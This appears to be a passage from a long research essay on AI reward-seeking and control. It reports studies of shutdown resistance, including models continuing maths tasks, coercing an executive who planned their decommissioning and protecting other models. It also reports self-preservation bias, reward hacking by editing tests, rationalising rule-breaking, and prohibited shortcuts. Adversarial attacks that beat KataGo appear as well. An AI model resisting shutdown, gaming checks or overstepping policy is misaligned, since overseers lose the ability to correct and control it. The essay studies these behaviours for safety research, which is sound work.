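Language models complicate Turner's case, as Turner has since acknowledged. They learn about rewards and training from text before reinforcement learning begins, so this later training may reinforce thoughts about reward from early on. Language models don't fit Cohen's case neatly either. In an interview with the Center for AI Policy, Cohen counted chatbots trained on human feedback as reinforcement learners, "just not very strong ones", because most of their ability comes from imitating human text.

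### Testing whether language models seek reward

The simplest experiment gives a model direct control of its reward. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) has a model produce an answer and grade it from 0 to 1, and the grade is the model's reward. The model gets the most reward by giving every answer a 1, even nonsense. In the experiments, models did inflate their grades. However, training would reinforce high grades even in a model with no concept of reward, so this result fits Turner's account as well as Cohen's.

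A more informative test changes what a model believes about its reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's outputs. A model aiming for a high score behaves the same as one aiming to help its users whenever the grader rewards helpfulness, so the researchers had to test cases where the two aims conflict.

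The researchers trained two copies of a model on about 9,200 invented documents each, including memos, news articles and academic papers. One copy's documents described a grader that prefers double quotation marks in code and company leaders who prefer single ones. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. A model that follows the company's leaders should use single marks in the first case and double in the second, while a reward-seeker should do the opposite. The documents never showed a model acting on either preference, so the copies had no example to imitate. The researchers also kept the preferences out of the prompt, because a capable model might have recognised a test there.

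They checked the method on three models that they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right target for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, possibly because it had learned its role less thoroughly.

Højmark and colleagues then examined four checkpoints (saved versions) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The model's tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew during the run. Its choices changed much less when the documents put users, leadership and a fictional EU law in conflict, so the later checkpoints were not just more responsive to whatever the documents contained.

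The same method can test honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could then complete its work only by using the tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents: grader rewards finishing the task | Documents: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In both conditions, the documents said OpenAI's leaders had the opposite preference to the grader's. The late checkpoint had broken its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it saw any documents, so the large change came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty. It kept its promise when it believed this would score well, even though the documents said OpenAI's leaders wanted the task finished at any cost.

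Training a model to cheat also made it more sensitive to the grader's preferences. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two models that had learned to edit the tests they were supposed to pass. On one choice of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original. The documents didn't mention the exploit, which suggests that the models had learned something broader than the exploit itself.

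This experiment is close to the one needed to distinguish planning from trial and error, and it counts against the view that training leaves models indifferent to reward. But writing code in the style a grader scores highly is much less serious than seizing the grader or guarding it against people. The measure also doesn't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to avoid retraining. The rising trend comes from a single training run, mostly on short tasks, and the researchers revised their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably.

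Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) provide further evidence in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a study that OpenAI published. They found that o3 and newer models reasoned more about grading and oversight as capabilities training went on. Models may also reason this way without writing it down. Højmark and colleagues cite tests in which Anthropic researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader. The model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the representation had been helping it to score well.

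Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found results closer to Turner's picture. They trained versions of gpt-oss-20b to follow a written constitution that forbade causing harm and gaming evaluations, then rewarded both these models and the original for breaking its rules. One reward was for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. After 60 training steps, the original model's rate of harmful answers had risen from 8 to 82 per cent, while the rate for the models trained on the constitution was 60 per cent. After 120 steps, the rates were about the same. On programming tasks that could only be solved by cheating, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3 to 38 per cent, and training on the constitution didn't prevent the other models from learning to cheat too.

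In 92 per cent of their harmful answers, the models trained on the constitution first argued that their rules didn't apply, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The original model did this in 34 per cent of its harmful answers. Reward had changed what the trained models did, but the reasons they wrote were often about the rules. However, written reasoning can leave out the real cause, and Khursheed and colleagues didn't vary what the models believed about the grader.

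### Designs that break an assumption

The argument doesn't apply to an agent that breaks one of the six assumptions. Cohen thinks this is unlikely to happen by luck. Cohen's personal estimate, based on figures meant to be optimistic, is a 10 per cent chance that every dangerously advanced agent would break at least one assumption if some developers weren't trying to make this happen. But designers can deliberately build an agent that breaks one.

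One way is to shorten the agent's horizon. If the agent in the camera example maximises only its next reward (γ = 0), the test is worthwhile only if p is above 60 per cent. Cohen's design, Boxed Myopic AI, puts the agent in a sealed room with a human operator and divides its operation into episodes. The agent maximises only the reward in the current episode, which ends before the door can open, so it gains nothing by influencing the outside world. But an agent in a sealed room can't easily take part in a fast-moving economy, and many developers will want agents that plan further ahead.

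Another option is to train a program to imitate people instead of maximising reward. It then has no incentive to seize power unless the people it copies would do so. In the Center for AI Policy interview, Cohen said that such a program might need more than human ability to predict people well, but would use it to produce actions no more competent than theirs. Developers who want a more competent program may retrain it towards some other objective, which brings the incentive back.

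Quantilisation is a compromise between imitating people and maximising reward. A quantiliser takes the actions that an imitator might produce, ranks them by expected reward, and picks at random from the top few per cent. If it draws from the top 1 per cent, no action is more than 100 times as likely as it was for the imitator. A disaster that a person would cause one time in a million then has a probability of at most one in 10,000. Cohen worries that an imitator in an unfamiliar situation will be unable to predict what a person would do and will spread its probability over many actions. If the imitator gives a manipulative message a chance of one in 1,000, the quantiliser may send that message one time in ten.

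A risk-averse agent judges each action by the worst result among the hypotheses it finds plausible. In the camera example, honest work earns 0.6 under either hypothesis. Covering the lens earns 1 under one and may earn nothing under the other, so the agent leaves the camera alone. This violates the second assumption, because the agent turns down an experiment that would earn more on average. It may turn down useful experiments for the same reason. Cohen has designed such an agent in theory, but told Hear This Idea that an attempt to build one was running into trouble.

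Everitt and colleagues describe "current-RF optimisation", in which an agent predicts the outcomes of its plans and scores them with the reward function it has now. In their example, a grid contains one diamond and three rocks, and the agent earns 1 for each diamond in a goal area and loses 1 for each rock. If an ordinary reward maximiser could rewrite its reward function so that rocks earn 1 each, it would do so and collect the three rocks for a reward of 3. A current-RF optimiser would score the three rocks as −3, so it would gain nothing by rewriting the function. It may still protect its current function from correction, as Omohundro predicted, so designers have to remove that incentive too.

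This works against tampering with the function but not with the camera, because the current function also gives a picture of a "1" a score of 1. Everitt and colleagues have a separate remedy for tampering with the function's inputs and show that the two remedies can work together. Cohen objects that the second remedy requires the agent to already know its environment, which is unrealistic outside simple games.

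Cohen also doubts that an off switch would be enough, even if the agent is indifferent to it. The agent might start a second program to secure its reward, and that program would keep running after people switched off the agent.

### A ban on agents nobody can test

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) turned the argument into a policy proposal. If people tell an advanced system to maximise reward and can withhold that reward, the system has a strong incentive to remove them from the process. The paper extends this argument to "long-term planning agents", algorithms designed to prefer whichever plan they expect to serve a goal better over a long period.

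Testing can't show whether a very capable agent of this kind is safe. To find out whether it would escape human control, testers would have to give it a real opportunity, and it might escape. If they only simulate the opportunity, an agent that recognises the simulation can behave well until they release it. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that a test could work for years on agents that don't recognise it as a test and then fail on the first one that does.

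Cohen, Kolt and colleagues therefore want governments to ban the building of sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, control the resources needed to make them, and require reporting. Cohen would relax the ban once researchers could show that a particular design was safe, and accepts that until then it would also cover some harmless systems.

The case for the ban requires only that all six assumptions might be true of some such agents and that nobody can tell which ones. Deciding which agents the ban should cover is harder. Regulators can't directly measure whether an agent could defeat human control, so the law would have to use proxies for capability, and a poorly chosen proxy could ban useful systems or allow a dangerous one.

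## Agents trained against an opponent that adapts

In most of the models described so far, only one side learns. Harris and Suo's simulated human and the filter in the Atari experiment both stayed fixed while the agent trained against them. Real people change their methods when an agent gets around the old ones. Researchers have studied contests between learners mainly in games, where two programs train against each other or one trains against a fixed copy of the other.

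### Why a learning opponent breaks the standard model

In an ordinary MDP, only the agent acts. An opponent adds a second action, b. As Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Policies*, this makes no difference if the opponent's policy is fixed. The agent can average over the opponent's moves and treat the result as part of the environment:

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ π(b | s) × P(s′ | s, a, b), summed over b, where π is the opponent's policy.

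If the opponent learns, its policy π changes, and so does the left-hand side. The agent's estimates then describe how the opponent used to behave. The agent causes some of this change itself, because the opponent learns from the agent's actions. The proof that Q-learning converges assumes fixed probabilities, so it no longer applies.

In the "friend or foe" task from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, an agent repeatedly chooses between two boxes, one with a reward of 50 and the other −50. A foe keeps a running estimate of how often the agent picks each box and puts the 50 in the one it picks less. A Q-learning agent comes to prefer the box that has given the best rewards, and the foe then puts the 50 in the other box. An agent that picks at random averages zero. An agent that knew the foe's rule could get the 50 in every round after the first by alternating. Each time it picked box 1, the foe's estimate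 for that box would rise above one half, so the foe would put the 50 in box 2, which the agent would pick next.

### The threatened MDP

Gallego, Naveiro and Rios Insua (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning under Threats*, extended the MDP to cover such cases. Their "threatened MDP" adds the adversary's possible actions and a belief p(b | s), the probability that the agent gives to each of those actions in state s. The agent's table has an entry for every combination of state, own action and adversary's action, which it updates as follows:

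Q(s, a, b) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a, b) + α [r + γ max E[Q(s′, a′, b′)]].

E averages over the adversary's next action b′ according to the agent's beliefs about the adversary, and the maximum is over the agent's own next action a′. The agent then picks the action with the highest average value under those beliefs.

The agent's beliefs about the adversary can be more or less sophisticated. A level-1 agent counts the adversary's past moves and expects them to continue at the same rates. A level-2 agent assumes that the adversary is a level-1 learner. It uses a second table to estimate what the adversary has learned to value, and predicts the adversary's next move from that.

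In the friend-or-foe task, the foe exploited an ordinary Q-learner. A level-1 agent that gave most weight to roughly the last five moves averaged about zero reward. A level-2 agent earned a positive reward, even though the foe did not learn in quite the way that agent assumed. Gallego and colleagues got similar results for the Q-learner and the level-2 agent when the agent had to walk across a room to reach the boxes.

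A level-2 agent plans its workarounds, but the designers built in its ability to do so, let it observe every move the adversary made, and had it assume that the adversary's gains were its own losses. The experiment shows how much a model of the opponent can help an agent, but not that ordinary training would produce such a model.

Ružejnikov and Guy (2026), in *Robust sequential decision-making in adversarial environments*, gave the agent a way to plan ahead in a threatened MDP. They tested it in a game where two players race for two coins on a 7×7 grid. A player wins by taking both coins, and 30 per cent of moves go in the wrong direction. One version of the planner knew these probabilities and the other had to learn them. Its opponents included a Q-learner and a simple program that always walked towards the nearest coin. The table shows the results after 40,000 games in the version where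 players can't push each other.

| Planner | Opponent | Wins | Losses | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the probabilities | Q-learner | 40.6% | 1.4% | 58.0% |
| Learns the probabilities | Q-learner | 26.9% | 4.1% | 69.0% |
| Knows the probabilities | Coin-chaser | 16.8% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| Learns the probabilities | Coin-chaser | 5.0% | 16.1% | 78.9% |

The planner did well against the Q-learner, which did not model the planner. When the planner had to learn both how the game worked and how its opponent behaved, it lost to a program that knew where the coins were and did no learning. Modelling an opponent can also slow an agent's learning. A Q-learner that used Gallego and colleagues' method did slightly worse against the planner than an ordinary Q-learner did, because it had a larger table to fill in.

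The planner's method assumes that the opponent eventually settles into a stable policy. The planner counts all past moves equally, so each new move changes its beliefs less. It would therefore mispredict an opponent that behaved predictably for thousands of games and then changed. Ružejnikov and Guy suggest giving older observations less weight, and describe a full solution for changing opponents as an open problem.

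### Hide-and-seek

The best-known experiment in which both sides learn is the game of hide-and-seek in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019). One to three hiders and one to three seekers moved around a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Each hider received 1 point per step if all the hiders were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. For the first 40 per cent of each game, the seekers couldn't move and nobody scored. Agents could grab objects or lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it. The agents received no reward for using objects.

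The two teams trained against each other and went through six stages.

1. The seekers chased and the hiders ran away.
2. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes and lock them in place.
3. About 75 million games later, the seekers learned to climb into the shelters with ramps.
4. Within another 10 million, the hiders learned to move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before the seekers could move.
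5. After 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to take a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter.
6. The hiders learned to lock all the boxes before building.

Baker and colleagues had expected the sequence of strategies to end when the hiders locked the ramps away. The ramps stayed locked, and for some 270 million games the seekers seemed to have no tool left. But the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground, so an agent on top of a box could move the box by holding on to it.

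Nobody had intended this, and OpenAI, which ran the experiment, hadn't known that the environment allowed some of the strategies. Agents found other flaws in the physics. Packt Hub, a technology site, describes hiders that removed the ramps from the play area and seekers that launched themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. Some hiders fled the play area behind a shield of boxes.

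The agents found these workarounds through training. The experiment also shows that a side can learn the right defence and still do worse. The hiders' reward kept falling after they learned to lock the boxes, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock them all. Teams of three locked 36 per cent more boxes than a single hider.

The contest didn't go beyond six stages. Baker and colleagues thought the game had too few possible strategies for more, and fewer stages appeared when they varied the layout less. An arms race in a richer environment might last longer, but this experiment can't show how long.

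### An opponent that wins by lying down

Gleave and colleagues took a trained player, stopped its learning, and trained a new opponent to beat it. In one game, a simulated humanoid runner tries to cross a finish line while a blocker tries to stop it. The runner had trained for at least 680 million time steps against blockers that were also learning. The new blocker trained for 20 million time steps, and its reward depended only on whether it won or lost.

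The new blocker never learned to stand up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner stumbled and fell without being touched. The new blocker won 86 per cent of games, compared with 47 per cent for a normal one.

To find out why the blocker was winning, Gleave and colleagues gave the runner a false reading of the blocker's position, fixed at a typical starting point. The runner then won 99 per cent of games against the blocker on the ground, so the blocker had been winning by affecting what the runner saw. Blinding the runner is a poor defence, however, because a normal blocker beat the blinded runner 78 per cent of the time. Blockers that moved at random or lay motionless won less than 1 per cent of games, so training had found particular positions that disrupted the runner's policy, not just strange behaviour.

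The attack was weaker in sumo wrestling, where a player that falls over loses. The trained opponent learned to kneel in the middle of the ring, which worked very well against one of three humanoid victims, but it did worse than ordinary opponents against the other two. The attack performed poorly against four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest that victims are easier to attack when the opponent controls more of what they observe, and the four-legged body has fewer joints to observe.

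### Beating a superhuman Go program

The simulated runner was not very skilled, so more training might have removed its weakness. Go, a board game in which players place stones to surround territory and capture enemy groups, provides a harder test because programs have far surpassed the best humans. *AI Finds A Way* uses the program AlphaGo's "Move 37", which defied centuries of accepted play, to illustrate that the same optimisation can produce both breakthroughs and exploits.

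Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They used much the same method that had produced KataGo, except that the adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies.

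The first adversary tricked the Go program KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. After the researchers added a rule that prevented KataGo from passing too soon, this adversary lost all 1,000 test games. They then trained a new adversary against the patched program, and it learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, which it then captured. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

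A Go program plays better when it examines more positions, called "visits", before each move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than any human, but the ring attack beat it in 97 per cent of games. With 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move, it still lost 72 per cent of games. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs.

One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from game records and won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. The expert even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. The world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one in July 2026, as 강 (2026) reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. Shin, by contrast, received a two-stone head start in at least the first two games and had five hours of thinking time, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move,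 according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026).

Ke Jie, the Go champion who lost to AlphaGo in 2017, said in a livestream that people can now beat the best programs by pretending to play very badly, even after giving the programs a nine-stone head start (凤凰网, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). His remark is weaker evidence than a controlled test, and his belief that the trick would have beaten AlphaGo is also untested.

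### Defended versions of the program

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began including a small share of training games that started with the ring attack already under way. This worked against the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 version of KataGo playing with only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47 per cent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

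Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo and two defences of their own in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). For the first defence, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. For the second, they built a Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the usual design caused the weakness. New attackers beat all of these systems at some search settings. The table includes a figure from *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's summary of the research.

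| Defended program | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
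| After nine rounds | Ring, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and the rules then forbid it to recapture. The other attacks are variations on the ring. Human players find the variations about equally easy to deal with, but KataGo learned to handle particular rings without learning what they had in common. This is another example of the nearest unblocked strategy, since a small change to the attack KataGo had been trained to resist was enough to make it work.

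The defences did make attacks harder. After nine rounds, the program nearly always beat earlier attackers when it looked ahead, and the separately trained attacker hardly ever won once the program used 4,096 visits. During the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defences. But the final attacker needed only 26 per cent of the computing that had gone into the defended program, and the separately trained one needed less than 5 per cent. Finding a new attack therefore takes more computing than patching a known one, but much less than building a strong program. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough variety of attacks, or using a defence that keeps updating while the attacker learns, might eventually work, but they tested neither approach.

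### Who benefits from learning

An attacker that can keep practising against a defence that doesn't change will often find a way through. People who rely on one filter or a finished list of bans are vulnerable in the same way as KataGo, and so is an AI whose network stops changing after release. People could study copies of that AI and use other programs to search for its weaknesses, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo.

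An agent that is very strong on average can therefore still be beaten. This counts against Cohen's assumption that a sufficiently advanced agent would beat any suboptimal opponent in a winnable game. One could reply that a sufficiently advanced agent would notice that it kept losing in the same way, which KataGo can't do because it doesn't learn between games. That may be right, but it is a claim about how the agent learns and needs a separate argument.

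People opposing a capable AI would also lack much of what helped the attackers. In Go, both players have the same moves and nobody can change the rules. Outside a game, people might cut off an agent's access to a computer, and the agent might act where nobody is looking. The score is known in all these games, so a losing side can clearly tell that something is wrong, but people overseeing an agent may learn of a failure only late, as in the Road Runner experiment.

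The largest difference between these trained opponents and people trying to stop an agent is the amount of practice. A person playing one round of hide-and-seek per minute without stopping would need more than 700 years to play the 380 million games that came before the seekers rode boxes. The Go attackers could likewise lose any number of games, limited only by computing time. When Wang and colleagues tried the ring attack on two other superhuman programs without training against them, it won only 6.1 and 3.5 per cent of games. A person who had learned the method did beat one of those programs, but only after a computer had discovered the method. Go players had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before. People facing a dangerous agent may get only a few attempts, and the agent could learn from a failed one what to expect.

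## Language models told that they will be shut down

The Go attackers and hide-and-seek players learned from thousands or millions of games. A language model told that it will be shut down usually hasn't practised on that test, so its response can show whether an agent works around an obstacle the first time it meets one.

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text, then to follow instructions, partly through rewards based on human judgements of its answers. In a further stage of reinforcement learning, it earns rewards for correct results on mathematics problems, programming tasks and other work that software can check. If a task stops before the model submits an answer, it typically earns no reward. This training might therefore reinforce behaviour that keeps a task going, along with the skills that developers want to teach.

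Shutdown tests became the best-known check of the argument because they address Omohundro's prediction directly, and outsiders can run them without knowing how a developer trained the model. The results also drew news coverage, including Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, which raised the possibility that models were developing a "survival drive".

### Palisade Research's experiment

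Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, reported its first results on shutdown resistance in 2025 and published a journal version in 2026. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave each model a series of maths questions, which it requested one at a time by running a command. Partway through, the model received a notice that its next request would trigger a shutdown. The researchers counted a run as resistance if the shutdown did not happen and the model answered more questions. They ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, according to *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI agents.

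In Thorstad's summary of the results, the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs when they had no instruction about how to respond to the notice. When the user's message told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 per cent of runs when the message told it to allow the shutdown even if this interfered with the task. Its rate fell to 2 per cent only when the message gave the shutdown instruction priority over "literally any other instruction".

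BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited* reports that models also resisted more when Palisade put the instruction to allow shutdown in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's message. In that condition, o4-mini resisted in 23.4 per cent of runs. *The Law of Stop* gives a maximum resistance rate of 97 per cent for models explicitly told to allow shutdown. That figure probably also comes from a system-prompt condition.

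Thorstad argues that the problem is largely with Grok 4 and that most results for the other twelve models count against widespread resistance. This is fair when the instruction is in the user's message, but it leaves out o4-mini's resistance rate when the instruction is in the system prompt, and the high rates of o3 and GPT-5 when there is no instruction. Thorstad's stronger point is that the experiment used a single task in which resistance did no significant harm.

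### Clarifying the instructions

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, ran a similar experiment at Google DeepMind, mainly on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used a stricter measure than Palisade's. They counted the model as compliant only if it immediately requested the next problem, letting the shutdown happen. Any other action counted as non-compliance, even trying to hand in its answers early. The table shows the results, each from 1,000 runs.

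| Condition | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Told that allowing shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| Also told that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
| Asked to shut down only after finishing the task | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions, over 500 runs each. Full compliance in 1,000 runs suggests that the true failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent, at least for that wording.

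When Gemini failed to comply despite the advance instruction, it wrote that it needed to finish its task or at least avoid losing its progress. Rajamanoharan and Nanda attributed this to ambiguity about which of two conflicting instructions ranked higher. However, their clarified message also told the model to keep requesting problems, because it had sometimes done nothing as a way of accepting shutdown. Some of the earlier failures were therefore attempts to obey, so the rise in compliance from 84 to 100 per cent can't all be due to a clearer ranking.

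Palisade had meanwhile run further tests, varying the wording and position of the instruction. Compliance rose sharply, but some resistance remained. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's wording in their own environment, it worked less well than their own wording. The two groups disagree less than they seem to, because Palisade does not attribute the behaviour to a wish to survive either. The journal version of its paper is titled *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*.

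The BlueDot replication, a one-week project, used Palisade's published code to test both findings on o4-mini. The model resisted in about 15 per cent of 100 runs with Palisade's system prompt, and in none of 100 runs with wording based on DeepMind's. Differences between the two teams' software therefore don't explain DeepMind's result for this model. But 100 runs are too few to rule out resistance in up to 3 per cent of runs with that wording.

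### Three explanations

If a model resists shutdown because it prefers to go on existing, it should also resist after finishing its work, and resist more strongly when it expects to be wiped. DeepMind's models did neither, which is good evidence against a strong preference in those models. But Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that a weak preference could have given way to the instructions. They included the warning that the model would be wiped only alongside the wording that had already produced full compliance.

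This explanation is more plausible in other experiments. *The Law of Stop* describes an Anthropic study in which leading models in a simulated company tried to coerce an executive who planned to decommission them in 79 to 96 per cent of runs. A commenter on the DeepMind post pointed out that most models still tried coercion when they had no assigned goal and their replacement had the same goals as they did. Anthropic's researchers suspected a combination of causes, including a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the set-up. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) covers a related test in which models protected a different model from shutdown. Neither self-preservation nor an unfinished task of their own easily explains that behaviour.

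The large effect of wording is explained by confusion about which instruction takes priority, but this fits Grok 4 less well, since it usually resisted shutdown even when told to allow it at the expense of the task. Another commenter compared the test to a maths quiz in which you have been told to hand over your pen if asked. Few people would think they were supposed to hide it. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that an escape room was a better comparison. If a voice announces that taking the key will end the game early, a player may well assume that getting round this is part of the puzzle.

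The remaining explanation is that the models are driven to finish their task. This is consistent with the finding that models that had already finished always complied, and it is what we would expect from the argument about reward. Omohundro's chess robot also resists shutdown only so that it can carry out its task. Evidence against a survival drive therefore doesn't weaken the argument.

Much of the debate under the DeepMind post was about this point. One commenter argued that preventing shutdown to finish a maths task is the kind of reasoning that would lead a more capable system to seek power, whatever its task, and that the model merely gives explicit instructions more weight for now. A researcher from the DeepMind team thought the source of the goal matters a great deal. If a model adopts the goal in its prompt, the same prompt can state that allowing shutdown always comes first. Such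 an instruction might not override a goal that training has instilled and that persists across conversations. Palisade's and DeepMind's experiments tested only goals given in the prompt.

These experiments show that some models will act against a shutdown after merely being told that it is coming, without first having lost reward because of one. This is relevant to the step of the argument that the Atari experiment did not test, in which an agent interferes with the means people use to stop it. But nothing was at stake in these experiments, and Gemini often treated the situation as a possible puzzle.

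### Shutdown requests during ordinary work

More recent tests use more realistic tasks. *ShutdownMod* (October 2026) cut recordings of AI agents' work short at different points, inserted one of six shutdown requests and asked a model to respond. The model could stop, postpone, refuse or check whether the request carried a trusted operator's signature. Seven models each faced 9,000 such tests. They failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of cases on SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs), 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2 (tasks in a command-line terminal) and 1.4 per cent in recorded sessions with real developers.

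The researchers also ran tests without the signature check, and a third set in which the request was a fake that somebody might have planted in a file the agent was reading. The agent should carry on when the request is fake. The table shows the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Failed to comply, could check signature | Failed to comply, could not check | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
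| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Much of what looks like resistance in the middle column may be caution about who sent the request. Without that caution, a stranger could easily stop a model. Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the requests it couldn't check, but it complied with every request it could check, and only one planted request fooled it.

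Caution can't explain all of the failures, because 61 per cent of those in the developer sessions, roughly 180 cases in 21,000, came after the model had received confirmation that the request was genuine. Some models explicitly put the task first, and Kimi K3, when warned about its budget, decided to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out. But in 18.5 per cent of the failures in these sessions, the model agreed to stop and then chose the option to postpone, which looks more like a mistake than resistance.

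Failures did not consistently increase with later requests, although a drive to finish might be strongest when the work is nearly done. On SWE-bench, they rose from 0.3 per cent for the earliest requests to 1.2 per cent for the latest. On Terminal-Bench 2, they peaked around the middle of the recording and fell to 1.9 per cent by the end. In the developer sessions, they hardly changed.

These rates can't be compared directly with Palisade's, because a model fails *ShutdownMod* simply by continuing its work, and the test has no shutdown mechanism to interfere with. Grok 4.6's low rates therefore don't show that its developer has eliminated the behaviour that Palisade found in Grok 4.

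In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven office-like tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that company policy usually prohibited. In one task, the agent had to submit its analyses before the company retired the computer it was using. In another, it had to save a training run that was about to be terminated to cut costs. Models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did, while two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of the cases. The computer-retirement task was among the three that produced most of the shortcuts, but the training-run task was not.

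Shortcuts increased most when the researchers blocked the official procedure, rising from 4 of 210 runs in the standard version to 37 of 210. Telling the model that success was critical made no difference. Where the shortcut was allowed, making it useless for the task lowered its use by 7.6 percentage points. In most runs with a shortcut, the agent tried the official procedure first. The argument about blocked routes predicts this pattern, although most agents facing a blocked procedure still didn't take the prohibited shortcut. GPT-5.5, for example, reported a budget shortfall and left the task incomplete.

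*The Law of Stop* cites a higher figure from another benchmark of harmless, realistic scenarios, in which models resisted shutdown about 16 per cent of the time. Current rates range from zero to nearly half, depending on the model, the wording and whether the model can tell who is asking. The strongest models in *ShutdownMod* almost always stop when they can verify the request.

### Before and after reinforcement learning

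None of these results shows that reinforcement learning causes the resistance, because all the tests used finished models. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to give the same shutdown test to saved versions of one model from before, during and after reinforcement learning. The available comparisons measure related behaviour instead, and their results conflict.

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 23 models whether an organisation should replace its AI system with one that scored slightly better. Each model answered 1,000 such questions twice, once in the role of the existing system and once in the role of the replacement. The self-preservation rate is the share of questions on which the model favoured the existing system in the first role and the replacement in the second. A model that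 chose only by score would have a rate near zero.

Two versions of Qwen3-30B share the same base model, but the rate was 76.6 per cent for the Instruct version and 33.2 per cent for the Thinking version, which had further reinforcement learning to reason at length. This is the opposite of what one would expect if such training created a drive for self-preservation. However, the Thinking version may have a lower rate mainly because it reasons before it answers, rather than because of the training itself. When Migliarini and colleagues switched off written reasoning in the smaller Qwen3-8B, the rate rose from 41.6 to 85.6 per cent without any retraining.

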